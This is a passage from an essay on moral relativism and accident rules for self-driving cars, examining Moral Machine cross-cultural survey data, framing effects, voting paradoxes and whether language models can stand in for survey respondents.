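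The cluster names only loosely describe their member countries. According to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, the Western cluster includes Kenya and South Africa. When the researchers divided the countries into nine groups instead of three, they placed Vietnam and Tunisia with the United States and Britain, and Brazil with Russia and Poland.

Awad and colleagues compared these nine groups with a standard map of the world's cultural regions. If we label each group with its most common region, about 59% of countries match their group's label, which is much better than random grouping would achieve. But about two in five do not match, so a carmaker could not safely infer a country's answers from its region. A separate problem is deciding whether the "society" whose beliefs should count is one of these groups, a single country or something smaller.

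### Weaker preferences and opposite preferences

The clusters are easy to misread because they are based on comparisons with the average country. The Eastern cluster's low score for sparing the young means that people there preferred the young less strongly than people elsewhere did, not that they preferred the old.

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, checked this in the original data, which they needed as a benchmark for testing language models. In all 130 countries, respondents favoured larger groups over smaller ones, younger people over older ones, and people of higher status over those of lower status. The preference for saving more lives was weakest in Japan, with an effect of 0.374, but respondents there still spared the larger group in about 69% of decisions.

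The Moral Machine's own website can give a different impression, because it rates each country from 0, for the weakest preference in its ranking, to 1, for the strongest. On sparing the young, China scores 0.10 and the United States 0.63, which looks like a deep disagreement. But Ng and Kasneci's figures imply that the whole scale covers only effects from about 0.32 to 0.59. Converting the scores back into effects, and then into shares of decisions, gives approximately the following:

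| Country | Score for sparing the young | Effect | Share of decisions sparing the younger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.10 | 0.35 | 67% |
| Japan | 0.28 | 0.39 | 70% |
| United States | 0.63 | 0.49 | 74% |
| Mexico | 0.68 | 0.50 | 75% |

Suppose a car programmed to follow each society's own standard must hit either a younger or an older pedestrian, and the two are alike in every other way. If it does what most answers favour, it spares the younger one in all four countries. The difference between 67% and 75% would matter only if the car's rule considered how strong the preference was, as well as which pedestrian most answers favoured.

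Pölzler correctly describes the clusters as differing in how much weight people give to certain preferences. But the argument works only if majorities in different clusters hold opposing preferences, and the Moral Machine data contains no example of this for number, age or status when each is considered separately.

Countries are more likely to have opposite majorities where opinion is nearly even. Awad and colleagues report that respondents in nearly all countries, but not all, preferred to spare women. For sparing pedestrians and for staying on course, the weakest country effects are close to zero, so some countries may lean one way and some the other. But an effect of 0.02 is a split of 51% to 49%, and a small sample is not enough to tell which option most of the population prefers.

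Differences in strength can also reverse a decision when two preferences conflict, as the preferences for youth and for obeying the signal do in the case of the boy and the adult. If we treat the effects as rough weights, the worldwide preference for youth (0.49) outweighs the preference for obeying the signal (0.35), so the car spares the boy. In China, the weight for youth is only about 0.35. If Chinese respondents care about the signal as much as the average respondent does, the two weights are almost equal, and a slightly stronger concern for the signal would make the car spare the adult.

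This is a reason to investigate the case, not a finding about China. The effect of age is an average over large and small age gaps, and the boy and the adult may be only 20 years apart. People may also be more forgiving of a child who ignores a signal than of an adult who does, in which case the weights cannot simply be compared.

It would be better to count each country's answers to this exact dilemma, and the researchers have made their data public, but small countries would have almost no such answers. If the site chose group sizes evenly, about one age dilemma in 30 set a single boy against a single man. A hundred people who each completed one session would have faced about seven such dilemmas in total, and the signals would have matched this dilemma in only some of them.

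Pölzler's relativism depends on what a majority of people believe. These figures also fail to establish that because they are shares of decisions, not of people. Suppose 40% of a population always spares the younger group, and the other 60% spares it 45% of the time. The younger group then survives in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 67% of decisions, the same share as in China, although most people lean slightly towards sparing the older group. This pattern may be unlikely, but it is consistent with the published averages.

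### National traits that go with the differences

The differences between countries are related to several other characteristics of those countries, which would be unlikely if the differences were only noise.

Respondents in more individualistic countries had stronger preferences for saving more lives and for saving the young. The correlations are moderate, between about 0.4 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Awad and colleagues link the age result to the emphasis collectivist cultures place on respect for older people.

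Respondents in richer countries with stronger legal institutions had a stronger preference for sparing pedestrians who cross legally over those who cross illegally. The preference was 3.4 percentage points stronger for each standard deviation a country scored higher on the World Bank's measure of the rule of law. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weaker institutions are used to seeing others break rules and go unpunished. If so, the universalist's reply about facts applies here, because respondents may differ only over how reckless it is to cross against a signal.

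Respondents in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. The preference for sparing women was stronger where women had better prospects of health and survival.

People in countries culturally closer to the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, tended to give answers closer to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. But when Awad and colleagues combined cultural and geographical distance in a statistical model of 65 countries, the model accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how far countries' answers were from American ones. Culture therefore seems to be only part of the explanation.

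### Who answered

The Moral Machine became famous online, and anyone could take part. About 70% of the participants who gave their details were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as "the final word on societal preferences", though they add that the respondents may resemble the people most likely to adopt self-driving cars early. This resemblance does little to help a relativist, because a society also includes the people a car might hit, whether or not they would buy one.

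Awad and colleagues tested how much the imbalance mattered in only one of the 130 countries, the United States. They divided American respondents by age, sex, income and education, and gave more weight to groups that were rarer in the survey than in census data. Only the weak preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. This correction assumes that people who found the website answer like people of the same age, sex, income and education who never heard of it.

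Because the respondents were volunteers, the survey could understate or overstate how much societies differ. Young graduates in Jakarta and Boston may have more in common with each other than with their grandparents, so a survey that mostly reached such people would understate the differences. It could overstate them if the site attracted different kinds of people in different countries. Awad and colleagues raise the possibility that wealthy people were especially overrepresented in very unequal countries, which could partly explain the stronger preference there for sparing high-status characters.

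Small national samples add random error. If a country had 101 respondents, the lowest number in the analysis, and each completed one session, they would have made about 200 decisions about age. The margin of error would be roughly plus or minus 0.12, while country effects for age span only about 0.32. Ng and Kasneci found the two strongest preferences for the young in Guernsey and Réunion, both small territories. Random error makes rankings of small countries unreliable but hardly affects the United States, which had hundreds of thousands of respondents.

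Some societies are almost entirely missing from the survey. Only ten of Africa's 54 countries reached 100 respondents, and six of those are south of the Sahara: Angola, Kenya, Madagascar, Mauritius, Nigeria and South Africa. With so few, the clustering program could hardly have identified an African cluster even if one exists. It had to group each country with the others it most resembled, which is why South Africa appears beside Canada. A relativist cannot use the survey to determine how a car should behave in the other 44 countries.

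Awad and colleagues also collected the answers before self-driving cars were common, and they thought opinions might change once real people began to die in accidents involving these cars.

### Later comparisons

Most later cross-national research has used trolley cases instead of cars. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to three such cases on another part of the Moral Machine site. In each case, a bystander can save five people by sacrificing one. The bystander diverts the trolley towards one worker in Switch and pushes a large man off a footbridge to stop it in Footbridge. In Loop, the bystander diverts the trolley as in Switch, but the one worker's body stops it from reaching the five.

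On average, 81% of a country's respondents favoured sacrificing one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied considerably. Americans were among the Western respondents most willing to sacrifice one person, while Chinese and Japanese respondents were among the least willing in Asia. Studies that compare only these countries may therefore exaggerate the difference between East and West.

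Average approval of pushing the man in Footbridge was 51% and varied widely between countries, so majorities almost certainly approved in some countries and disapproved in others. For Switch, the average was 81%, so a country could be far less willing than most and still have a majority in favour.

Most accident rules deal with choices more like Switch, since the car changes course and someone dies as a side effect. Keeling's motorcyclist is closer to Footbridge, because the car would drive into him to save the crowd. Cultural differences may matter more for a rule about cases like the motorcyclist's than for one about whether to swerve from five people towards one.

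Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person in countries with high "relational mobility", where it is easy to leave old friends and make new ones (correlations between 0.56 and 0.67). They cite evidence that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices, so expressing that view may be riskier where friends are hard to replace. That risk might change what people believe, or only what they are willing to say. A relativist would need to know which, because a car should not follow an opinion that people express only to keep their friends.

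The respondents in this study were also volunteers, and the researchers estimate that about a third were young, college-educated men. The researchers knew of no group that had tried to survey nationally representative samples on moral preferences in so many countries.

Other researchers have found the same ordering. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, describes a study by Bago and colleagues in which people in all 45 countries were more willing to sacrifice one person in Switch than in Footbridge. It also describes one of the few studies of a remote community, in which Indigenous participants from the Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, had a weaker preference than Canadians for saving the greater number. People like them are probably rare among visitors to websites about self-driving cars, so online surveys may miss some of the widest differences.

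Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, gave English and Chinese participants versions of Switch and Footbridge. Both groups were more willing to flip the switch than to push the man, but the Chinese participants were less willing to flip it than the English ones. They were also asked how many people out of 100 would find the action morally acceptable. In both countries, participants' estimates were higher than their own willingness to act would suggest, and the gap was larger among the Chinese. What people say they would do is therefore a poor measure of what they think their society accepts. The study was small, with 94 people in the English sample, most of them graduates.

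Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, come closer to providing the evidence a relativist carmaker would want. They surveyed a representative sample about ordinary traffic, where a car constantly shifts small risks from one road user to another. Participants chose manoeuvres in interactive diagrams, and many accepted some risk to themselves to benefit others. But the survey covered only Germany, so it cannot show whether people in other countries would choose differently.

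Online survey respondents in different countries give different weight to age, status and sex, and the differences are too systematic to be chance. When respondents had to choose, however, none of the 130 countries favoured the old over the young or the few over the many. Majorities probably oppose each other, if at all, only in closely balanced cases, and the case of the boy and the adult may be one of them. A relativist car that followed each country's majority would then behave the same way on both sides of most borders, except where two widely shared preferences conflicted.

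## How survey answers change with the way the question is asked

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that cars should ignore people's ages. Their answers might show whom they would spare if the car had to favour somebody, but not whether they think it should favour anybody. A relativist carmaker would need to know both.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much the forced choice had affected the results. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should behave, with a separate question for each characteristic, such as age. About half the participants had to choose between two policies, such as killing elderly people to save children or killing children to save elderly people. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of children and elderly people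 equally.

Among respondents who had to choose a side, 87.7% wanted to save women over men. When they could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did so. Adding that option reduced support for saving children over elderly people from 96.1% to 22.2%, with 77.3% choosing equal treatment, according to figures that Paulo and colleagues take from the study's supplement.

The third option had an advantage, however, because it alone did not mention killing. Some participants may have thought it meant that nobody would die. In a second study, of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Support for ignoring age dropped to 61.1%, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status. A majority made an exception for obedience to the law, with 53.1% preferring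 to spare people who obeyed it over people who broke it.

Hölzer, summarising Paulo and Kirchmair's book, reports that the share favouring people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% once participants could choose equal treatment. The two figures probably come from different samples. Hölzer describes a study with fewer than 1,000 participants, which fits the second study. Everyone in that study could choose equal treatment, so the 79.7% must come from the first. The fall is too large for the difference in samples to matter much.

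In a third study, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered victims' age, sex and status. Nearly 90% preferred the first car. But this study also forced a choice, because participants could not choose a car that considered age but ignored sex and status.

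Bigman and Gray also consider a version of the Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white victims. The combined answers might show a racial bias, but this would not mean that people wanted to share the road with cars that discriminated by race. The same could be true of the Moral Machine's actual results on sex and status.

Even the two forced-choice surveys produced very different percentages. Moral Machine visitors spared women in about 56% of decisions, while 87.7% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose a policy of saving women. A slight preference is enough to determine the answer when sex is the only difference between the victims, but in the Moral Machine's scenes the victims differed in several ways, so other preferences could outweigh it. Neither percentage measures how strongly people believe that sex should matter.

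### The reply from the Moral Machine's researchers

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that their visitors could not explicitly ask for equal treatment. They argue that visitors could still have ignored age when choosing, because the options in every scenario differed in at least two respects. If millions of people had done this, age would have had no effect on the results.

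That is true only if nearly everyone ignored age. Suppose 51% of visitors ignored it, and so spared the younger group about half the time, while the other 49% always spared the younger group. The younger group would then survive in 0.51 × 0.5 + 0.49 = 74.5% of decisions, which corresponds to the effect of 0.49 that the Moral Machine found. Its result for age is therefore compatible with a narrow majority that wanted the car to ignore age.

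Two countries could also have the same score for different reasons. In one, half the people might ignore age while the other half always spare the young. In the other, everyone might give age some weight but often choose on other grounds. Pölzler's car might need different rules in these countries, and no one could tell that from the published scores.

Awad and colleagues also object to Bigman and Gray's wording. They point out that one could describe equal treatment, just as accurately but much less attractively, as a policy of indiscriminately killing children and elderly people. The second study's more neutral wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

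Their best evidence comes from a previously unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could agree to answer further questions, which included nine sliders, one for each factor. The slider for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors could put it in the middle to show that age should not count. More than 99% of those who saw the sliders moved at least one, giving the researchers 585,531 sets of answers.

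Visitors' slider answers confirmed strong preferences for sparing humans, larger groups, younger people and pedestrians who cross legally. Their most common answer was the midpoint on sex, fitness, swerving, and whether to favour pedestrians over passengers. It was also the midpoint on social status, although they had tended to spare high-status characters in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues think the dilemmas may have revealed a bias against low-status people that visitors would not want cars to act on.

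The two research teams largely agree on status but not on age. The sliders may explain part of the disagreement, because each one started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, calculated from the choices the visitor had just made. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict their earlier answers. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at people who had moved the relevant slider, but someone who moves a slider may still stop too close to where it started.

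Neither team's evidence shows whether societies differ in how much they value equal treatment. Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, and they acknowledge that ethical preferences may vary between cultures.

### The disputed figure on saving more lives

Paulo and Kirchmair suggest that the most important finding of their book may be that most people think it right to protect the larger group. As evidence, they report that 81.6% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted to save more lives and 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer thinks they reversed the figures. On Hölzer's reading of page 6 of the supplement, 81.6% chose equality, which would remove a central piece of their evidence.

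Hölzer's reading is very probably mistaken, because other accounts of the supplement's tables support Paulo and Kirchmair. In the first study, 60.0% wanted to save more lives and 39.7% chose equality. If 17.9% chose equality in the second study, support for it fell by about 22 percentage points, which is within the range of 16 to 27 that Awad and colleagues report from comparing the two tables. If 81.6% chose it, support rose by 42 points. Bigman and Gray describe lawfulness as the only substantial difference between the two studies' results, which they could hardly have written if support for equality on numbers had more than doubled.

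Nearly 40% of participants in the first study chose "equally" on this question, which is still puzzling. They could have wanted opposite things. Some may have wanted the car to give one person and five people the same chance of survival. Others may have meant that each life counts the same, which is the usual reason for saving the five.

### What people mean by equal treatment

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that most people want impartiality, which means leaving victims' personal characteristics out of the decision. They take this idea of impartiality from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It rules out some reasons for a decision but does not determine what the car should do.

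Suppose a car will hit a woman if it stays on course and a man if it swerves. A car that ignores their sex could always stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between staying and swerving from one such accident to the next. Under the first rule, the woman always dies, while under the other two, each of them dies about half the time.

Some cases need more than one rule. If a car is about to hit a mother and her child and can save only one of them, by swerving left or right, a rule of staying on course would kill them both. A better impartial rule would first rule out the option that kills two people and then choose between the other two at random.

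Paulo and colleagues tested whether the number of people who want impartiality depends on which impartial rule they are offered. They asked 102 people about nine scenarios in which a car had to run over one of two people. The two were a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, or a man and a woman. Each pair appeared in three scenarios, and participants could choose which person the car would hit or choose an impartial rule. That rule was inaction in one scenario, random choice in another and alternation in the third.

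Participants chose the impartial option 68.08% of the time overall. They chose it 76.14% of the time when it meant doing nothing, 66.99% when it meant choosing at random and 61.11% when it meant alternating. The type of victim made a larger difference. The impartial option received 89.54% of answers in the scenarios about sex and 73.53% in those about status, but only 41.17% in those about age. In the other 58.83% of answers about age, participants preferred to save the child.

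Earlier researchers had interpreted support for random choice differently. Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found that people were less outraged by cars that killed at random than by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, even a group they would not have favoured. Paulo and colleagues think people like random choice mainly because it is impartial. The greater popularity of inaction supports this view, although inaction may also appeal to people because no one has to choose a victim deliberately.

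The result for age conflicts with Bigman and Gray's second study, in which 61.1% of participants wanted the car to ignore age. The table shows how the answers changed with the options.

| Options besides saving one group or the other | Save the young | Impartial option |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 96.1% | Not available |
| Treat both groups' lives equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 22.2% | 77.3% |
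| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 38.8% | 61.1% |
| Inaction, random choice or alternation (Paulo and colleagues, average of three scenarios) | 58.8% | 41.2% |

Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wording may explain the difference, though they caution that the studies are hard to compare. Bigman and Gray asked directly about equality without saying what it would involve, while the later study asked people to endorse a particular rule. It is easier to agree that age should not matter than to agree that the car should alternate between killing children and killing elderly people.

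With 102 participants, the margin of error on the 41% figure is about 10 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap. The samples could still differ in other ways. If the wording explains the gap, many people support impartiality in general but reject it once they see what it requires. A relativist would have to decide which answer expresses these people's moral belief.

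In the case of the boy and the adult, the way the question is asked could change who should be spared. The Moral Machine's worldwide results suggest sparing the boy. But a rule to ignore age and stay on course would kill him, because he is in the car's path. So would a rule to ignore age and spare whoever obeyed the law, which a slight majority in Bigman and Gray's second study preferred. None of these studies gave people this exact case with an impartial option, and Paulo and colleagues think people might reject impartiality when one victim has caused the danger by jaywalking.

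### When the outcome is uncertain

In all the surveys so far, the participants knew who would die. People seem to judge differently when the outcome is uncertain.

*To crash or swerve?* (2018), a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, summarises two experiments by Björn Meder and colleagues. In the first, 872 people read about a pedestrian who suddenly appears in front of a car. The car can brake in its lane and risk hitting the pedestrian, or brake while swerving and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%, and the chance of hitting the bystander was 50% or unknown.

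In general, more than 85% of participants wanted the car to stay in its lane, but only about 70% did when the car could not estimate the risk to the bystander. Nobody chose to swerve when the risk was 20% for the pedestrian and 50% for the bystander. When both risks were 50%, participants still considered staying more acceptable than swerving. Meder and colleagues think people regard staying as a reasonable default, even if it does not minimise the expected harm, because it follows the normal rules of driving and keeps the car easier to control.

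Inaction was also popular in Paulo and colleagues' study, but each of Meder's scenarios involved one person in the road and one on the pavement. Meder's participants might have wanted the car to swerve if five people had been in the road.

The second experiment, with 766 people, tested the effect of hindsight. When the car stayed in its lane, people's views on what it should have done did not depend on whether it hit anyone. When it swerved, about 40% preferred swerving if it hit nobody, but fewer than 20% did if it hit someone. The car had the same information when it swerved in both cases. A survey taken soon after a widely reported crash could therefore find less support for swerving than one taken a month earlier, even if people had learned nothing new about the risks.

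Krügel and Uhl asked Germans about much smaller risks in ordinary traffic. Participants saw a self-driving car between two other vehicles and could move it left or right in 99 small steps. Any collision would kill everyone involved. Moving the car closer to one vehicle made a collision with that vehicle more likely, and a position in the middle made an accident least likely overall.

A car that only tried to avoid accidents would stay in the middle. On average, participants placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it, and they moved it further as the imbalance grew. The shift was small, about two steps for each increase of one in the passenger ratio. Participants also tended to give a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger, even though they knew a collision would be equally deadly for either.

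People in this study could give the fuller car a little more room without abandoning the other one, so they did not have to decide who would die. They may have disagreed more than the average shows, since a small average shift could mean that everybody moved the car slightly or that a minority moved it a long way. Krügel and Uhl started with a representative sample, but only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered both comprehension questions correctly and entered the study. Those who remained may reason about risk differently from the German population.

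### Judging as a citizen and as a passenger

Much of the evidence that people approve of self-sacrificing cars but do not want to buy them comes from six online surveys in the United States, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015). In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. Only 23% of participants in the second survey approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

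In the third survey, people imagined themselves in the car with someone else, such as a family member. They approved of the sacrifice less when that person was a relative, but their average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. Their answers changed much more when they were asked about buying the car. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to minimise deaths.

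In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. An algorithm that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car participants would buy themselves. In the sixth survey, participants said they were less likely to buy a self-driving car if the law required it to minimise deaths, with a median likelihood of 21, compared with 59 without such a law.

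Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else to have cars that they would not buy themselves. The results do not clearly show that moral beliefs are unstable. Participants mostly still thought the sacrifice was right when they imagined being its victims, although they did not want to make it. A relativist who wanted to follow these participants' moral beliefs could end up installing the opposite rule by asking them which car they would want.

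People may be less selfish about small risks than about certain death. In Krügel and Uhl's study, some participants imagined that they were passengers in the self-driving car, while others judged the situation from outside. Both groups chose similar positions for the car, even though the passengers were accepting a higher chance of an accident to protect a vehicle with more people in it. The participants faced no real risk, however, and Bonnefon's results show that people can be much more willing to approve of a policy than to live with it.

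Answers may also depend on how a scenario presents each person's position. In *Perspective-taking accessibility informs prosocial judgments in sacrificial scenarios*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2025) gave participants either full or partial access to the different points of view in a collision. In one partial version, the participant is the only passenger in a car when ten pedestrians appear ahead. According to the title, this access affects how far people's judgements favour others. A neutral survey would therefore have to consider how it presents each position, as well as avoid loaded words.

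### Asking the same people again

The differences described so far are mostly between groups who answered different questions. To find out whether individuals have stable beliefs, researchers could ask the same people about the same dilemmas several weeks apart and count how many gave the same answers. If many people switched sides at random, the totals might barely change, and a survey could look reliable even though few of its respondents had settled views.

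The Moral Machine's sliders are a partial substitute, because the same people answered two kinds of question about the same factors. More than 99% moved at least one slider, but this does not by itself show that their answers were very unstable, because the starting positions were rough estimates. Each session contained only two dilemmas designed to test age. Someone who ignored age and chose on other grounds would have about a 50% chance of favouring the same age group in both. If the site relied on those two dilemmas alone, about half of such people would find the slider set to a preference they did not have, and moving it would correct the estimate without showing any change of mind.

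The two sets of answers also came from the same visit, so they cannot show whether people would answer the same way a month later. Krügel and Uhl invited some participants back, but only to check their understanding. Of 57 people shown two positions for the car, 50 correctly identified the one with the lower probability of an accident, so confusion is unlikely to explain the original results.

Awad and colleagues leave open whether people have a single, stable set of preferences that different methods measure differently, or preferences that are fragmented, inconsistent and not yet settled. The evidence on sex fits the first possibility fairly well, because large majorities chose impartiality under every wording that allowed it. The evidence on age fits the second better, because each new version of the third option changed the result by 16 points or more. Alternatively, people may have stable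 but complicated views about age, such as that a car should protect young children but otherwise ignore age. Questions about children and elderly people cannot distinguish this view from a general preference for the young.

### Language models in place of respondents

Surveying every society carefully, with several wordings and repeated questions, would be expensive. A carmaker might be tempted instead to ask a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, how people in each country would answer.

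*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models come closer to the Moral Machine's overall results. The improvement follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in model size reduces the remaining difference by about the same proportion. But the human preferences in those results come from forced choices, so even a model that matched them perfectly would not show whether people wanted the car to choose on those grounds at all.

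Models also tend to exaggerate people's preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a 2024 study by Takemoto in which models favoured one side almost every time where people were more evenly divided. A model that always spares the young agrees with most Moral Machine decisions in both China and Mexico, but it cannot reproduce the difference between 67% in one country and 75% in the other. It would also be a poor guide when youth conflicts with another consideration, such as obeying the signal.

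*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes a study by Jin and colleagues that extended the Moral Machine's method to 107 languages and compared 19 language models with people's preferences in each country. Most of the models agreed only weakly with those preferences. Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person may not help, since the paper cites evidence that such descriptions change a model's moral decisions much more than the corresponding traits change people's. The exaggeration was greatest for political descriptions, so a model told to answer as a conservative or a progressive may exaggerate how such people would answer.

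Newer models have done better on other moral questions. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi and Papadopoulou, 2025) compared models' answers with two international surveys of moral attitudes. Many older or smaller models showed almost no correlation with the surveys, or a negative one. GPT-4o and other more advanced models had much higher, positive correlations, though problems remained for certain topics and regions.

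*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that small models were far more permissive than the people they were supposed to represent. It compared how likely each model was to complete a sentence about a country with opposite judgements, for instance that a practice there is always or never justifiable. On a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), people in the World Values Survey gave the practices an average score of −0.58, while the models' averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.47. The models' scores also varied much less, with a variance of at most 0.021 compared with 0.075 in the survey. All these models had fewer than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, so the result is weak evidence about current models, which are vastly larger.

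A high correlation with a published survey would not be enough for a carmaker either. The model may have learned from text that reports the survey's results, in which case it is repeating known answers and might do much worse in a country that nobody has surveyed. A substitute for surveys would be most useful in such countries, including the 44 in Africa that had too few respondents for the Moral Machine's analysis. But researchers would have to survey people there to check the model's answers.

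## Turning a society's beliefs into a rule for cars

Even if a carmaker knew what every person in a country thought about every possible crash, it would still lack an accident rule for a relativist car. Pölzler accepts that relativists have to define "society", "majority", "moral" and "belief" before anyone can follow a society's majority moral belief.

### Where one society ends

Pölzler thinks that if the Moral Machine's clusters count as societies, a car might need only two settings for how much weight to give to sparing the young, one for the Eastern cluster and one for everywhere else. If societies can be as small as Bavaria or South Carolina, it might need hundreds or thousands.

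The choice of boundary can also change which rule is right. For example, the people in a country of 100 might disagree about whether cars should spare whoever is crossing legally.

| | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 24 | 36 | 40% |
| South | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| Whole country | 56 | 44 | 56% |

If the whole country is one society, the rule is right even in the north, where most people reject it. If the two regions are separate societies, a car has to stop following the rule when it enters the north. More data would not settle whether the country is one society or two, because the table already records everybody's opinion.

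Pölzler's reason for counting local people's beliefs is that their lives depend on the rule. This seems to favour the smaller unit, since northerners are most at risk on northern roads. But the same reasoning would favour a single city or street over the north, and it would give a say to southerners who drive north every day. A relativist could use national borders instead, because governments regulate traffic at that level, but then a border that diplomats drew a century ago would help determine whom it is right for a car to kill. The 100 people could not settle the boundary by voting either, because northerners might want a separate society and southerners might not, and someone would first have to decide whether to count the two regions' votes together.

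### When no belief is dominant

It is also unclear whether 56% is enough. Pölzler asks whether relativists should accept a simple majority or require a larger one. If they required two thirds, the rule about legal crossing would be neither right nor wrong in this country, even though the car would still have to act.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how a society could decide which options to accept, given what its members think of them. They hold that the right threshold of support depends on the application, with 90% appropriate in some settings and 40% in others. That is sensible for a voting procedure, which people can design to suit their purposes. But for a relativist, the threshold is part of what makes a moral claim true, and it is hard to see what could make 50% correct and 67% a mistake.

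With three options, there may be no majority view to find. Suppose three equally large groups rank three accident rules as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Save more lives | Protect the law-abiding | Stay in lane |
| Group B | Protect the law-abiding | Stay in lane | Save more lives |
| Group C | Stay in lane | Save more lives | Protect the law-abiding |

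Groups A and C prefer saving more lives to protecting the law-abiding. Groups A and B prefer protecting the law-abiding to staying in lane. Groups B and C prefer staying in lane to saving more lives. Each rule therefore loses to another by two to one. If a parliament with these opinions voted between two rules and then between the winner and the third, the third would always win, so whoever set the order of votes would choose the rule.

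A relativist can reply that moral truth depends on what people believe to be right, not on how they rank the options, so we should ask each group which rules it finds acceptable. If every group accepts its first two choices, each rule has two-thirds support and all three count as right. If every group accepts only its first choice, each rule has one-third support and none counts as right. Either way, the programmer has to choose on some other basis. Dong and colleagues expect this kind of result. Their procedures only exclude options that a society should not accept, and leave the final choice for later.

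The example is contrived, and if any one group made up more than half the population, its first choice would beat the other two. The Moral Machine would be a poor way to look for such cycles, because each of its dilemmas has only two outcomes, which can tie but can't form a cycle. A real car, though, may be able to steer left, steer right or brake in its lane.

### Which answers express moral beliefs

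People may have different reasons for thinking a car should stay in its lane. One person may think that swerving into a bystander is morally wrong, another that staying in lane is the convention on the road, and a third may want predictable cars because she walks to work. Only the first reason is clearly moral. Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish morality from convention and personal preference. They dispute, for example, whether moral beliefs must concern harms and benefits, and whether they must motivate the people who hold them.

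The Moral Machine asked "What should the self-driving car do?", and the answers don't show which of these reasons a person had. If 10 of the 56 supporters in the country of 100 people were only reporting a convention, 46 would hold the moral belief, which is less than a majority.

"Belief" is ambiguous too. It could mean a gut reaction or a judgement reached after careful thought. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, provide some evidence about when the difference might matter. They estimated the values of 1,727 American visitors to the Moral Machine and timed them over 22,451 decisions. The visitors tended to take longer when their estimated values favoured both outcomes almost equally. Such dilemmas are also the most likely to divide one country's majority from another's, so gut reactions may be least clear in the cases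 where a relativist most needs to know them.

Considered judgements have a different problem, because most people will never think carefully about accident rules. Suppose 200 citizens discuss the case of the boy and the adult for a weekend, and most of them change their minds. The rest of the country has not changed its mind. A relativist who follows the 200 is following a belief that the society might come to hold but does not yet hold. Screening survey answers for haste and bias, as Savulescu and colleagues recommend, raises a milder version of the same problem.

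### Learning a rule from millions of answers

Computer scientists have proposed ways of turning survey answers into a rule without first settling these questions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argue that since ethicists cannot agree on the true principles, a car can use society's combined opinions as an approximation. Their system applies only when the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. It has four steps:

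1. **Collect comparisons.** People choose between pairs of outcomes. The researchers used about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine.
2. **Learn each voter's preferences.** The system describes each outcome x by 23 features, such as the number of girls or doctors involved and whether they are crossing legally. It gives each voter a list of weights β, one for each feature, so that an outcome's score is β·x, the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The probability that the voter prefers x to z is Φ(β·x − β·z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as x pulls ahead. The system picks the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.
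3. **Summarise.** The system averages the weights of all the voters.
4. **Choose.** In an emergency, the car scores each possible outcome with the average weights and takes the one with the highest score.

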